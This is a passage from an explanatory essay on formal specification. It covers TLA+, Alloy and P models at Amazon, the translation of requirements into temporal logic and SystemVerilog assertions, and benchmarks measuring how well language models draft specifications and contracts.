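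The best evidence comes from models of designs, which engineers usually check by machine without proving anything about the code.

### Partial models and automatic checks

Lightweight formal methods replace full proofs with partial specifications and automatic checking. Daniel Jackson and Jeannette Wing (1996), in *Lightweight formal methods*, put the cost of a proof at roughly ten times the cost of the specification, but added that the specification alone often costs more than a project can afford. For those projects, free proofs would not have been enough. Jackson and Wing proposed being content with less in four respects:

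- the language, which should be simple enough for a tool to analyse
- the model, which should cover only the parts of the system whose risks justify the work
- the analysis, which should be good at finding errors, even if it can't prove that there are none
- the way partial specifications fit together, since a large system needs several and engineers have to check that they agree

They would reject the simplest form of the design argument. They call it naive to presume that formalization is useful in itself, and point out that engineers can think carefully about sets and functions without a formal language. They think the only benefit unique to formal methods is that a machine can analyse the result.

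TLA+ and Alloy are two widely used languages for such models. A TLA+ model consists of variables, their starting values, and a list of actions. Each action states when a step can happen and what it changes. The engineer adds properties that should hold, and a model checker named TLC explores every possible step from the starting state and from each new state it reaches, until a property fails or no new states turn up. To keep the number of states manageable, the engineer fixes small sizes, such as three computers and two messages. The check is exhaustive within those limits but gives no guarantee beyond them. In Alloy, engineers describe states as sets and relations, and the tool searches for a counterexample up to a size they choose. Pamela Zave, who co-wrote the turnstile example, used Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, an influential protocol designed by an expert group at MIT.

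### A payment that disappears

In *What if the spec doesn't match the code?*, Hillel Wayne sketches a model of a program that takes numbers off a queue and adds them to a total. An outside service runs the queue and sometimes delivers a message twice. Programmers can't change that behavior, but the model includes duplicate delivery as a possible step because the design has to handle it.

Suppose the numbers are payments and the queue holds a single payment of 5. The property to check is that the total is 5 whenever the queue is empty. The checker finds a violation that takes two steps. The program adds 5 while the service keeps a copy of the message, and then the program adds the copy, bringing the total to 10.

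An obvious repair is to keep a list of the payments already counted and discard any that turn up again. Suppose the list and the total are in separate databases. The program first records the payment on the list, then adds it to the total and removes it from the queue. It may crash between these two steps, and after restarting it carries on with whatever is in the queue. This model has only six reachable states, but the property fails in one of them:

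| Step | Payment in queue? | Payment on list? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | no | 0 |
| The program records the payment | yes | yes | 0 |
| The program crashes and restarts | yes | yes | 0 |
| The program finds the payment on the list and discards it | no | yes | 0 |

Reversing the order doesn't help, because if the program adds the payment first and crashes before recording it, it counts the payment again after restarting. The two changes have to happen in a single transaction, so that a crash can't separate them. The model then has three reachable states, and the property holds in all of them.

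The question of where to store the list came up only when the engineer turned the requirement "count every payment once" into a model and had to specify which changes happen together. The checker showed that the answer mattered. If the team had been counting page views, it might reasonably have kept the separate databases and accepted an occasional error.

The property is still too weak. A program that never read the queue would satisfy it, because the queue would never be empty. As a safety property, it rules out bad states. To exclude the idle program, the specification also needs a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually.

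### What Amazon's engineers found

The best-known industrial account is *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014), which reported that engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems and gave details for parts of four. Some engineers wrote in PlusCal, which is closer to ordinary code and can be translated automatically into TLA+.

| Part of the system | Lines of specification | Result |
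|---|---|---|
| S3 storage: network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
| S3 storage: redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB database: replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS storage: volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager: shared data structure | 223 | no bugs; missed a liveness bug because nobody checked liveness |
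| Lock manager: replication | 318 | 1 bug; confirmed that an optimization was safe |

Together, these specifications, about 3,000 lines in total, exposed ten bugs in the original designs. Tim Rath, who designed DynamoDB's replication, had tested the code extensively with simulated network failures and had written detailed informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. The checker, running on ten machines, found a bug that could lose data but took at least 35 steps to trigger. Careful thought about the design had not exposed this bug, which supports Jackson and Wing's view that the special benefit is mechanical analysis.

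In other cases the benefit came from writing the specification. One specification exposed no bugs but revealed important ambiguities in an algorithm's documentation. Chris Newcombe turned a colleague's prose design into a specification, and came to understand the design well enough to propose a change that greatly reduced the time needed to write data. Newcombe and colleagues say that engineers usually design for the case where nothing fails, then list what might go wrong, and stop well before they reach rare combinations of problems. Writing a specification makes them start with what has to go right. MIT's *Notes for 6.826 lecture 2* describe the Amazon paper as "about design, not correctness".

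The published version, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), reports that seven teams were using TLA+ and that engineers could learn it and get useful results in two to three weeks. In the later *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai write that many engineers outside the first teams struggled to become productive with it. The first users were probably unusually keen, since several had taught themselves. Because of this difficulty, many Amazon teams took up P, an existing language that Amazon has developed further since 2019. In P, engineers describe a design as state machines that send each other messages. TLA+ did not disappear, however, as slides from Amazon Web Services (2023) mention more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code repositories.

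Brooker and Desai also report that modelling the Aurora database in P and TLA+ helped engineers reduce a distributed commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5. They credit both the structured thinking that writing a model requires and the ability to check a bold change before making it.

The bugs in these reports are solid evidence, because the checker prints a sequence of steps that anyone can follow. Two engineers who independently modelled the same algorithm in different styles also found the same bug. But no second team built DynamoDB without a model, so nobody knows what other work would have found in the same weeks. The engineers also chose where to use TLA+, and the people reporting the results helped introduce it. *Industrial Use of TLA+* quotes Intel's experience, which is a little closer to a comparison. A design in which engineers had used formal models had the fewest bugs per line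 of chip-description code, even though the unit was new. But designs differ in many other ways, so the models may not be the reason. The one design bug that reached the chip in the modelled areas came from a false assumption about which parts would interact.

### Models that nobody ties to the code

Engineers who heard about TLA+ at Amazon usually asked how anyone knows that the code matches the checked design, and the answer in the 2015 paper is "we do not know".

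Wayne thinks a specification is worth writing even if it isn't linked to the code. When a system without one fails in production, the code may depart from the design, the design may rest on a false assumption, or the design itself may be wrong. Checking a model of the design makes the third much less likely, and Wayne considers design flaws the most expensive to fix and hard to diagnose. He has often seen people "fix" one as if it were a coding error, only for it to return later. His argument weakens over time, however, because programmers may change the code without updating the specification, and they then learn little from checking the old design.

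The two ways to tie code to a specification are to generate the code from it and to prove that separately written code matches it. Wayne considers both too expensive for most companies, partly because they require a more detailed specification. If machines found the proofs, more teams could afford the second way. They would still have to write the specification, but teams that already model their designs do some of that work anyway.

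Less laborious ways to check code against a specification already exist. MongoDB generated about 5,000 tests from a TLA+ specification. Amazon's PObserve, built in 2023, checks logs from tests or live systems against a P specification.

*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team specified ShardStore, a program, then 44,048 lines of Rust, that stores customers' data on disks for S3. The team wrote reference models, which are much simpler programs that should give the same results. For example, the real index uses an elaborate structure on disk, while its reference model is an ordinary hash table in memory. A test harness sends the same random operations to both and compares the results. The team runs tens of millions of random sequences before every deployment, some with simulated crashes, and uses other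 tools to check operations that run at the same time.

These checks kept 16 issues out of production. Two of the 16 were errors in the reference models, which came to only 450 lines, so even short and simple specifications needed checking. Code review later caught one bug that the checks had missed because every test used a cache so large that the faulty code almost never ran.

The specification was the small part of the ShardStore project too, even without proofs. The test harnesses took 8,422 lines, nearly nineteen times as many as the reference models. Two specialists spent nine months on the models and harnesses, and a third spent three months. After that, the engineers who built ShardStore took over most of the work, although none had experience with formal methods. They also used the models as stand-ins for the real components in ordinary tests, which gave them a practical reason to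 keep the models current. The specialists had first written models in Alloy and similar languages, but switched to Rust after discussing long-term maintenance with the team.

### Language models as modellers

Brooker and Desai expect language models to help developers write formal models soon. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, tested how well they could describe eleven existing systems in TLA+. After checking that a generated model is valid and runs, the benchmark measures two things:

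- **Conformance.** The real program logs its steps, and TLC checks whether the model allows the same sequence. This exposes models that are too strong, because they reject something the system does.
- **Properties.** TLC checks the model against properties that people have chosen, such as that no two threads hold a lock at once. This exposes models that are too weak, because a model that allows everything also allows that.

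Cheng and colleagues gave four language models the code for etcd's implementation of Raft, which has 2,159 lines, and asked for a TLA+ description. Only Claude Sonnet 4's was good enough to test for conformance and properties. It satisfied 69 per cent of the properties but scored only 8 per cent on conformance. Using an early version of Specula to translate the code statement by statement raised these scores to 92 and 15 per cent. Raft was much harder than a spinlock, a simple lock whose waiting threads keep trying to take it, for which Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100 per cent on every measure. All scores are for the best of five attempts, with up to three rounds of repairs.

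A description can therefore satisfy nearly all the desired properties and still match the system poorly. Cheng and colleagues noticed that language models sometimes imitated classic TLA+ models from their training data and left out details specific to the code. Anyone who saw only the property results might think the system was safe, when the checker had examined something closer to a textbook protocol. The generated models were still somewhat useful, since they reproduced known bugs in five systems.

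Those language models date from 2025, but language models also scored poorly in tests published in 2026 on a different task, writing TLA+ from an ordinary-language description. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), 30 language models wrote specifications with valid syntax in 26.6 per cent of cases and specifications that passed the model checker in 8.6 per cent. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) found that the best language model they tested wrote valid TLA+ 87 per cent of the time but correct TLA+ only 16 per cent of the time.

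Bisharat and colleagues measured how much these last two figures depend on what counts as correct. Their checker requires the names used in the original specification, so a sound answer with a different name can fail. Giving the language models those names raised the best score to 26 per cent. Other answers passed only because nothing ever happened in the model or the property ruled nothing out. On one fixed set of answers from all the language models, excluding such passes lowered the success rate from 10.0 to 1.7 per cent. Even the remaining passes show only that an answer has the named properties as the answer itself defines them, not that it describes the intended system.

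Proof scores rose quickly once provers could revise their attempts after each error. Specifications of existing code may improve in the same way, because comparing them with the running system can expose many mistakes. A new design has no running system to compare with. The parser and the checker can still detect that a specification is malformed or violates its own properties, but only people can judge whether it describes what they mean to build.

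### What survives delegation

Much of the value of a specification doesn't depend on who wrote it. If a machine had written an accurate model of DynamoDB, the checker would have found the same 35-step bug. Rath later added a feature for moving data between data centres to his specification, and the checker found a subtle bug in the feature's first design. A machine-written model could have been used for that too, as well as for generating tests and checking logs.

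The value of thinking a design through is harder to delegate. Suppose a team gives a language model only the sentence "count every payment once" and asks for a specification of the payment program. The specification has to state whether recording a payment and adding it to the total happen in one step. If the model assumes they do, the check succeeds. The team may then put the list and the total in separate databases and lose payments, without knowing there was a decision to make. A better tool would have the team make the choice, or at least list its assumptions. That would preserve part of the benefit, since answering such a question takes much less time than learning TLA+. But a person asked to approve a plausible assumption may think about it less carefully than one who has to write it.

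The Amazon accounts don't measure how much would be lost. Brooker and Desai say that writing a design down formally leads to deeper insights, but the engineers in their examples both wrote the models and checked them, so the effect of writing can't be separated from the effect of checking. A direct test would give some engineers a machine-written model, have others write their own for the same design, and later compare how well the two groups spot an unsafe change.

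Teams also learn about a design by writing the code and the proofs. *the spec driven development triangle* (2026) argues that implementing the code improves the specification. In its example, a project to run Python in Rust, programmers had a clear goal and a full set of tests but still discussed at length the right way to implement things. The seL4 team's proofs led to hundreds of changes in the specification. A team that delegates only the specification can still find mistakes in it while writing the code or the proof. If machines do all three, the team may not discover a wrong assumption until the system is in use.

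## Turning written requirements into temporal logic and hardware assertions

Chip designers have had largely automatic proof for decades, so chip verification is a test of the usual argument that automating proof leaves specification as the main difficulty. If the argument is right, specification should have become the main difficulty there well before language models could write proofs.

A digital circuit has a finite number of states. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *FVEval* that a model checker can therefore verify a property of the circuit without anyone having to write a proof. However, the search can run out of time on a large design. The properties are often one line long, which makes it fairly easy to measure how well machines write them.

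### Four meanings of one sentence

Researchers usually write such properties in linear temporal logic (LTL). It describes an endless sequence of moments, which for a chip are the cycles of its clock. In each cycle, a basic statement such as "the request signal is on" is either true or false. Four operators connect one cycle with others:

- G p ("always") holds if p is true now and in every later cycle.
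- F p ("eventually") holds if p is true now or in some later cycle.
- X p ("next") holds if p is true in the next cycle.
- p U q ("until") holds if q is true now or in some later cycle, and p is true in every cycle before that.

Take an arbiter, a circuit that decides when a component may use a shared resource. The requirement is that "every request is followed by a grant". Let r stand for "the request signal is on" and g for "the grant signal is on". The sentence has at least four reasonable translations:

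| Name | What it requires after a request | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual | a grant at some point, possibly in the same cycle | G(r → F g) |
| Later | a grant in some later cycle | G(r → X F g) |
| Deadline | a grant in the same cycle or one of the next two | G(r → (g ∨ X g ∨ X X g)) |
| Own grant | a later grant, with no new request before it | G(r → X(¬r U g)) |

Three short traces are enough to tell them all apart. Both signals stay off in every cycle that the table doesn't mention:

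| Trace | Eventual | Later | Deadline | Own grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r and g in cycle 0 | true | false | true | false |
| r in cycle 0, g in cycle 3 | true | true | false | true |
| r in cycles 0 and 1, g in cycle 2 | true | true | true | false |

Any two of the formulas disagree on at least one trace, so an engineer who picks the wrong one will accept some bad arbiters, reject some good ones, or both.

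The Own grant formula prevents two requests from sharing a grant by requiring the first request to have had its grant by the time the second arrives. This is too strong for an arbiter that lets requests queue up, because two requests followed by two grants would violate the formula even though each request gets its own grant. Allowing queues of any length would require counting the waiting requests, and no LTL formula can count without limit. Engineers can instead add a counter to the test code and state the property in terms of it.

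All four formulas are also too weak to rule out grants that nobody requested. An arbiter that turns its grant signal on and leaves it on satisfies all of them, so the team needs another property to exclude this behavior.

### The same property as a hardware assertion

Chip engineers mostly write properties as SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA), which are part of a language for designing and testing chips. The Deadline version looks like this:

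```
assert property (@(posedge clk) r |-> ##[0:2] g);
```

The part in the inner brackets makes the tool read the signals each time the clock rises. The code `##[0:2]` means "after 0 to 2 cycles". The implication operator `|->` starts the count in the cycle of the request. A second operator, `|=>`, starts it one cycle later, so the grant would have to come one to three cycles after the request. The first trace in the table passes with `|->` and fails with `|=>`, and the second trace does the reverse.

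Language models often choose the wrong operator. *FVRuleLearner* (Wan, Ho and colleagues, 2026) sorted models' incorrect assertions by the operator at fault. The two implication operators accounted for 50 to 64 per cent of the errors in three test sets, and temporal operators altogether accounted for more than 80 per cent. Mistakes in ordinary logic were rare. In some of these cases the English may have allowed either operator, since "followed by" doesn't specify whether the second event can happen in the same cycle as the first.

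### From patterns to whole documents

The first widely used aid was a catalogue of common kinds of property, which Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published in 1999 in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*. They observed that tools could already find certain errors automatically but were slow to move from research into practice. The catalogue shows how to write each kind of property in several formal languages. A user chooses a pattern, such as "response" for one event that must follow another, and a scope, which is the part of the run where the pattern applies.

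Scopes are where formulas become hard to write. Suppose every request must get a grant before the system shuts down, and q stands for the shutdown. The formula is

F q → ((r → (¬q U (g ∧ ¬q))) U q)

Few engineers would get this right unaided, but anyone can copy it from a catalogue and fill in the names. The three researchers also studied more than 600 properties that people had written for such tools. Over 94 per cent fitted one of the patterns, and over 70 per cent were either responses or statements that something always holds. A catalogue helps less with choosing among similar patterns, and an engineer who needs Own grant could easily settle for Eventual, the standard response formula.

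Another approach is to restrict the English in which requirements are written. In *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues describe a NASA tool whose users write requirements in sentences with a fixed structure and an exact meaning. A sentence has slots for scope, condition, timing and response, so the Deadline version might read "Whenever request, the arbiter shall within 2 ticks satisfy grant." The tool translates the sentence into temporal logic, explains it in words and diagrams, and lets the user check which sequences of signals the formula accepts. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022) describe such languages as a middle ground between ambiguous prose and mathematical formulas.

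The timing slot also makes the writer specify how soon something must happen, which people can leave out in ordinary English. In a talk about the tool, the NASA team took a requirement from a Lockheed Martin challenge problem and asked, "Instantly, or within a time limit?" Someone who knows the system has to answer that, whichever language the requirement ends up in.

Language models removed the need for restricted English. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) trained a model to translate English directly into temporal logic, using 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas. They replaced the specific statements in each pair with placeholders so that the model could learn the logical form of "whenever A, then B" whether the sentence was about robots or arbiters. But a direct translator produces a complete formula, and a user who suspects a mistake has to work out which part is wrong.

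*nl2spec* (2023) describes a tool that translates piece by piece instead. It links each fragment of the formula to the phrase it came from, and the user can add, change or delete these links without rewriting the whole formula. For the arbiter, the tool might link "followed by a grant" to F g, and a user who wants the grant in a later cycle would change the fragment to X F g. The researchers report that people in a user study used the tool efficiently on ambiguous sentences. This approach still depends on the user noticing that a fragment is wrong, and people often misread temporal formulas.

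The most ambitious systems read a design document and write the assertions for a whole chip component. One early system, AssertLLM, used three language models in turn, as described in *SANGAM* (2025). The first collected what the document said about each signal, the second matched the signals to names in the code, and the third wrote the assertions. Working from a whole document is a much larger job than translating a sentence someone has already chosen to formalize, because the system has to decide which properties matter. Some of those properties may not be in the document. According to *CHARGE* (2026), security properties have no formal specification to draw on and depend heavily on the engineer's expertise.

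### One reference, several good answers

Researchers score a formula in several ways. The weakest is a syntax check, which shows only that a tool can read the formula. A stronger test uses a tool to check whether the formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula that someone wrote beforehand, meaning that both accept exactly the same traces.

An equivalence test counts every difference from the reference as an error, even if the English requirement allows it. In one task from Kang and colleagues, the model has to write an assertion that when data enters a hardware queue, data eventually leaves it. The engineer's reference allows data to leave in the same cycle, while the assertion written by OpenAI's GPT-4o starts checking one cycle later. The English requirement allows either. If the queue held all data for at least a cycle, the model's timing would be the better choice, because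 any data leaving in the same cycle would have to be older data.

Kang and colleagues therefore also give partial credit when one assertion implies the other, and they consider many such answers reasonable. Partial credit avoids rejecting those answers, but it can also reward an assertion that checks nothing. GPT-4o had also left out the keyword "strong", which makes the assertion fail if the wait never ends. By default, SVA reports a failure only once success has become impossible, and with an open-ended wait the data could always leave in some future cycle. The model's assertion can never fail, even for a queue that never releases anything. It still received partial credit, because every reference assertion implies a statement that is always true.

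A reference formula can also be impossible to match simply because the written requirement is garbled. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that one sentence in a standard test set reads "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". The researchers couldn't work out what it meant even with the reference formula.

### Scores for temporal logic

Results for LTL vary widely between test sets. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced valid syntax 93.7 per cent of the time but matched the reference formula only 27.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and other general-purpose models of its generation matched the reference between 7 and 15 per cent of the time.

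The newest models do much better on short instructions. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, ran two of them once on each of three test sets and used a tool to check equivalence:

| Test set | Sentences | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that visits places, moves objects and takes photos | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% |
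| Statements about colours, with nested formulas | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The team wanted these scores for comparison with a small translator that runs on the robot. The translator answers a set of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place, by choosing from fixed options, so its formulas always have valid syntax. After training on similar examples, it scored 80.0, 66.3 and 95.4 per cent, so short commands in a familiar domain may not need a large model.

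Translation is still difficult for sentences like those in the middle row, which come from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026). That paper found that models succeed less often as formulas get larger and nest their temporal operators more deeply. The length of the English sentence mattered less consistently. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models usually succeed if a requirement breaks down clearly into a trigger, a response and a time range. But they kept failing on a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk while everyone else listens. Their formulas tended to cover the talking or the listening but not both.

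These scores probably overstate how well models would do on real requirements. The rover commands combine up to three instances of known patterns, which a language model then paraphrased, so each command has a settled meaning. Real requirements often have no settled meaning, as in the arbiter example. Schön and colleagues say that instructions written by people are scarce, and they want to collect more. Their results suggest that models are close to reliable at translating a short sentence whose meaning is already fixed, but don't measure how well a model chooses between two meanings when the writer hasn't settled on one.

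### Scores for hardware assertions

In 2024, Kang and colleagues tested how well language models turn English descriptions into assertions, using 79 examples in which engineers had written both the description and the reference assertion. GPT-4o did best. Of its assertions, 91.1 per cent had valid syntax and 45.6 per cent were exactly equivalent to the reference, or 58.2 per cent if partial matches are counted. It did about as well on 300 randomly generated assertions that GPT-4o itself had described in English.

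Most later work tried to give models more help. *Hybrid-NL2SVA* (2025) combined GPT-4o-mini with a search for relevant reference material and increased the number of correct assertions by 58 per cent. Wan and colleagues compared a model's wrong answers with the references, had it derive rules about which operator to use, and gave it the relevant rules when it met a new description. The best results came from OpenAI's o3-mini:

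| Source of the descriptions | Test items | o3-mini with three examples | o3-mini with learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 15 | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o, from random assertions | 60 | 48.3% | 78.3% |
| Pairs drawn from open-source chip designs | 200 | 68.0% | 91.5% |

Each assertion cost three cents or less. The 86.7 per cent is 13 correct answers out of 15, so it's a rough figure. The model also learned its rules from other references in the same test sets. If an author always uses "when A, then B" to mean a single cycle, the rules can capture that habit, and the score will rise without the model getting better at resolving the ambiguity for other authors. A company could still benefit from deriving rules from its own past assertions, if those assertions follow consistent conventions.

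*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) warns that a model may write a correct assertion for one version of a design but a wrong one after an engineer rewrites the code without changing its behaviour. A typical mistake is to leave out a condition when the code has several branches. For example, if an arbiter turns the grant off during a reset and otherwise turns it on after a request, an assertion that every request produces a grant is wrong because it ignores the reset.

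### Why a proved assertion may be worthless

When no reference exists, researchers can test assertions by running the model checker on a design they believe to be correct. An assertion that fails there is probably wrong, but one that passes may be true but useless.

Kang and colleagues also gave models only the code of a design and asked for the assertion most important to check. One design had four states, numbered 0 to 3, and could move from state 2 to state 0, 1 or 3, depending on its inputs. GPT-4o asserted that the state after 2 is always 0, 1 or 3, and the model checker proved it. This assertion rules out only that the design stays in state 2, so it would still pass if the designer had mixed up which inputs lead to which state. Yet it counts as a success, and by this measure GPT-4o solved 90 per cent of the designs of this type within five attempts.

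Injecting bugs is a better test of whether assertions are useful. If somebody changes a correct arbiter so that grants arrive after three cycles instead of two, the Deadline assertion fails and so catches the bug. The Eventual assertion still passes. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, applied this test to assertions that models had written from the specification documents of 83 open-source designs, without seeing the code. Each design had 20 faulty versions with one bug in each. These are averages for a single run:

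| Measure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Assertions proved on the correct design | 22 of 30 | 21 of 38 |
| Share of the design connected to the proved assertions | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Share of the design that the proofs depended on | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| Injected bugs caught | 10.2% | 11.7% |

The first three rows look good, and earlier benchmarks mostly measured only those. The last two show that the assertions checked little of what the designs do. For example, an assertion that the arbiter never gives two grants at once is connected to all the logic that chooses a winner. But if the final step of the circuit lets only one grant through, the proof depends on that step alone, and errors in choosing the winner go unnoticed. Combining the assertions from three runs helped somewhat. The best combined set, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 18.5 per cent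 of bugs.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may catch more. The injected bugs are small, artificial changes, which Wu and colleagues treat as a lower bound on what the assertions could detect. There is no score for human engineers, so the results don't show how far models lag behind them. Even so, 22 of 30 assertions were proved while only one bug in ten was caught, so a team that counted only proofs would greatly overestimate how well it had specified its chip.

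Wu and colleagues had also prepared the documents with a language model, which removed irrelevant material, put diagrams into words and reorganized the text. Experts then compared the result with the original clause by clause. For one design, a trigonometry unit, using the original document instead reduced the share of logic connected to the assertions from 75.6 to 37.2 per cent.

Giving the model the code as well as the document has mixed effects. Wu and colleagues tried this with code containing five bugs. On some designs, the model detected mismatches between the code and the document and wrote assertions that exposed the bugs. On some larger designs, it did worse than with correct code, apparently because it treated the faulty behaviour as intended.

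Automatic feedback carries a similar risk. In the workflow of *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026), an agent revises its assertions after a tool reports which ones fail and which parts of the design they don't cover. This kind of feedback made proof search improve quickly. But an assertion may fail because the design is wrong, and an agent that revises the assertion until it passes will have written the bug into the specification. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) points out that neither the design nor its faulty variants can provide an independent check on what a written requirement meant.

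### Did specification become the bottleneck?

People who work on translating requirements into formal specifications generally call it a bottleneck. Schön and colleagues call writing formulas one of the two main bottlenecks in applying formal methods, along with the size of system that tools can handle. Wan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both call writing assertions a major bottleneck in checking hardware. But all of them present ways to automate that work, and none reports how many hours it takes.

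Nobody seems to have published a separate figure for the time verification engineers spend writing assertions. The design-tool company Sigasi, summarizing a large survey of chip projects, reports that they spend 47 per cent of their time on debugging, more than on anything else. Some of that debugging presumably consists of finding out that an assertion was wrong and the design was fine, so a figure for writing alone would leave out part of the time spent on specification.

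SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that 72 per cent used SystemVerilog Assertions in an earlier edition of the survey, while only 35 per cent of designs went through formal property checking. Many teams, then, write assertions but check them only in simulation, on the inputs they try. This suggests that writing assertions is not the whole difficulty, since these teams have already written them and still don't prove them. Some of the gap is probably due to designs too large for a model checker.

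Some of it may be another kind of specification work, however. In a simulation, the test supplies the inputs, but a model checker tries every input that the engineer hasn't ruled out. The engineer must therefore also write down what the rest of the chip will never do. For example, an arbiter can satisfy Own grant only if the components wait for a grant before making another request. Without this assumption, the checker reports a failure that can't happen in a chip whose components do wait. If the assumption is stated but a component doesn't wait, the proof doesn't apply to the real chip.

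Sigasi also reports that the use of formal property checking in chip projects is growing by about 5.8 per cent a year, and the use of tools that run ready-made formal checks by about 8.7 per cent. These tools need less expertise because they come with their own properties, as Rust's borrow checker does. The difference in growth is modest, but it fits the argument, because teams are adopting automatic proof faster where they don't have to write the specification.

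## Language models that draft program specifications

Chip designers can run checks that come with ready-made properties, but most functions in a program do something specific and need their own contracts. Language models can now draft these contracts from comments, longer descriptions, existing code or a mixture of these. The model has to produce a precondition and a postcondition that a verifier can read. How far people can trust the draft depends heavily on the source material.

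### Drafting from the requirement or from the code

Suppose a shop charges 5 euros for delivery but delivers orders of 50 euros or more free, and a programmer writes the condition as "more than 50" by mistake. If a language model drafts the specification from the shop's rule, it will write that the fee is 0 when the total is at least 50, and 5 otherwise. The proof will then fail, because the program charges 5 euros for delivering an order of exactly 50. A model that drafts from the code will instead write that the fee is 0 when the total is more than 50. The proof will succeed because the specification contains the same mistake as the code, and a customer who orders exactly 50 euros of goods will still pay 5 euros too much.

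Drafting a specification from code makes sense when people already trust the code, for example when they want to prove that a faster version does the same thing. Daikon, a tool from the 1990s, did something similar without a language model by running a program many times and recording the properties that held in every run.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured the difference on 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 of them correct and 903 wrong. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro drafted contracts and loop invariants with their reasoning modes off, and a verifier named Frama-C tried to prove that each program met its contract. For the correct programs, success depended on what the models had seen:

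| What the models saw | Correct programs proved |
|---|---|
| The code | 22.7% |
| The requirement and the code | 18.5% |
| The requirement and the function's signature | 9.3% |

Even the best rate is low, partly because one missing loop invariant makes a proof fail. On programs without loops, specifications drafted from code succeeded about 61 per cent of the time.

Supplying the requirement along with the code led to fewer successful proofs, although the programs were correct. In one problem, a rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds every cell that shares a side with the previous rhombus. The program computed the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the count step by step, as the problem does, and the verifier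 couldn't prove that the definition agrees with the formula. The second contract is better because it would have exposed a wrong formula, but ranking drafts by how often the proof succeeds favors the first.

For the 903 faulty programs, the models saw both the requirement and the code but weren't told that the code was wrong. A contract faithful to the requirement should make the proof fail. Each model wrote a faithful contract for only about a quarter of the programs, based on up to 40 test cases per program. The true share may be higher, because this method couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's drafts.

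The verifier accepted a faulty program in 185 of 2,709 attempts. In 74 of these, the model's contract was too weak to exclude the bug. In the other 111, the model seems to have copied the code's wrong behaviour into the contract, although it had been given the requirement. Copying was the more common error for all three models and accounted for 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases.

### Scoring a draft

Researchers can also score a draft without proving anything about a program, by checking whether it accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones. They get the wrong results by changing correct ones or by running a deliberately altered program. In Lahiri's example, GPT-4 drafted a Dafny contract for finding the elements that two lists share. The draft, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong", says that every element of the result occurs in both lists and that the result contains no duplicates.

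The correct result for the pair [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] is [2, 3], and for the pair [3, 2] and [2, 3] it is [3, 2]. Changing these results gives six wrong ones: [2], [ ], [2, 3, 4] and [2, 2, 3] for the first pair, and [3] and [3, 3, 2] for the second.

| What the contract requires | Correct results accepted | Wrong results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The draft: whatever is in the result is in both lists; no repeats | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
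| Whatever is in the result is in both lists, and the reverse; no repeats | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 |
| The same, with the result in ascending order | 1 of 2 | 6 of 6 |

The draft is too weak because it accepts [2], [ ] and [3]. A program that always returned the empty list would satisfy it. So would an altered program whose loop stops one element before the end of the first list. That altered program produced [2] and [3]. The second contract is Lahiri's correction. The third is too strong because it requires an order that nobody asked for.

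The counts are reliable only if the cases are well chosen. If the only wrong results had been [2, 3, 4], [2, 2, 3] and [3, 3, 2], the faulty draft would have scored perfectly. If somebody had listed [3, 2] as a wrong result for the first pair, the corrected contract would have lost a point for accepting something harmless.

A stricter test is to prove that the draft is equivalent to a reference specification that a person wrote. Two specifications P and Q are equivalent if the same programs satisfy both:

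for every program f: (f meets P on every input) ⇔ (f meets Q on every input)

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to add two integers x and y. The reference specification requires result − x − y = 0, the model's draft requires result = x + y, and a few lines of algebra in Lean prove that the two are equivalent. Such a proof covers all inputs, so nobody has to choose test cases, but it needs a reference specification.

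Early evidence that drafts could be useful came from bugs in real software. In 2024 Madeline Endres, Lahiri and others published nl2postcond, a study in which models turned descriptions of functions into postconditions that a program can check while it runs. By Lahiri's account, the postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of faults from large Java projects, including some that Daikon had missed. That share is modest, but programmers' real mistakes are a better test than artificial alterations to code.

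### A benchmark with errors in half its references

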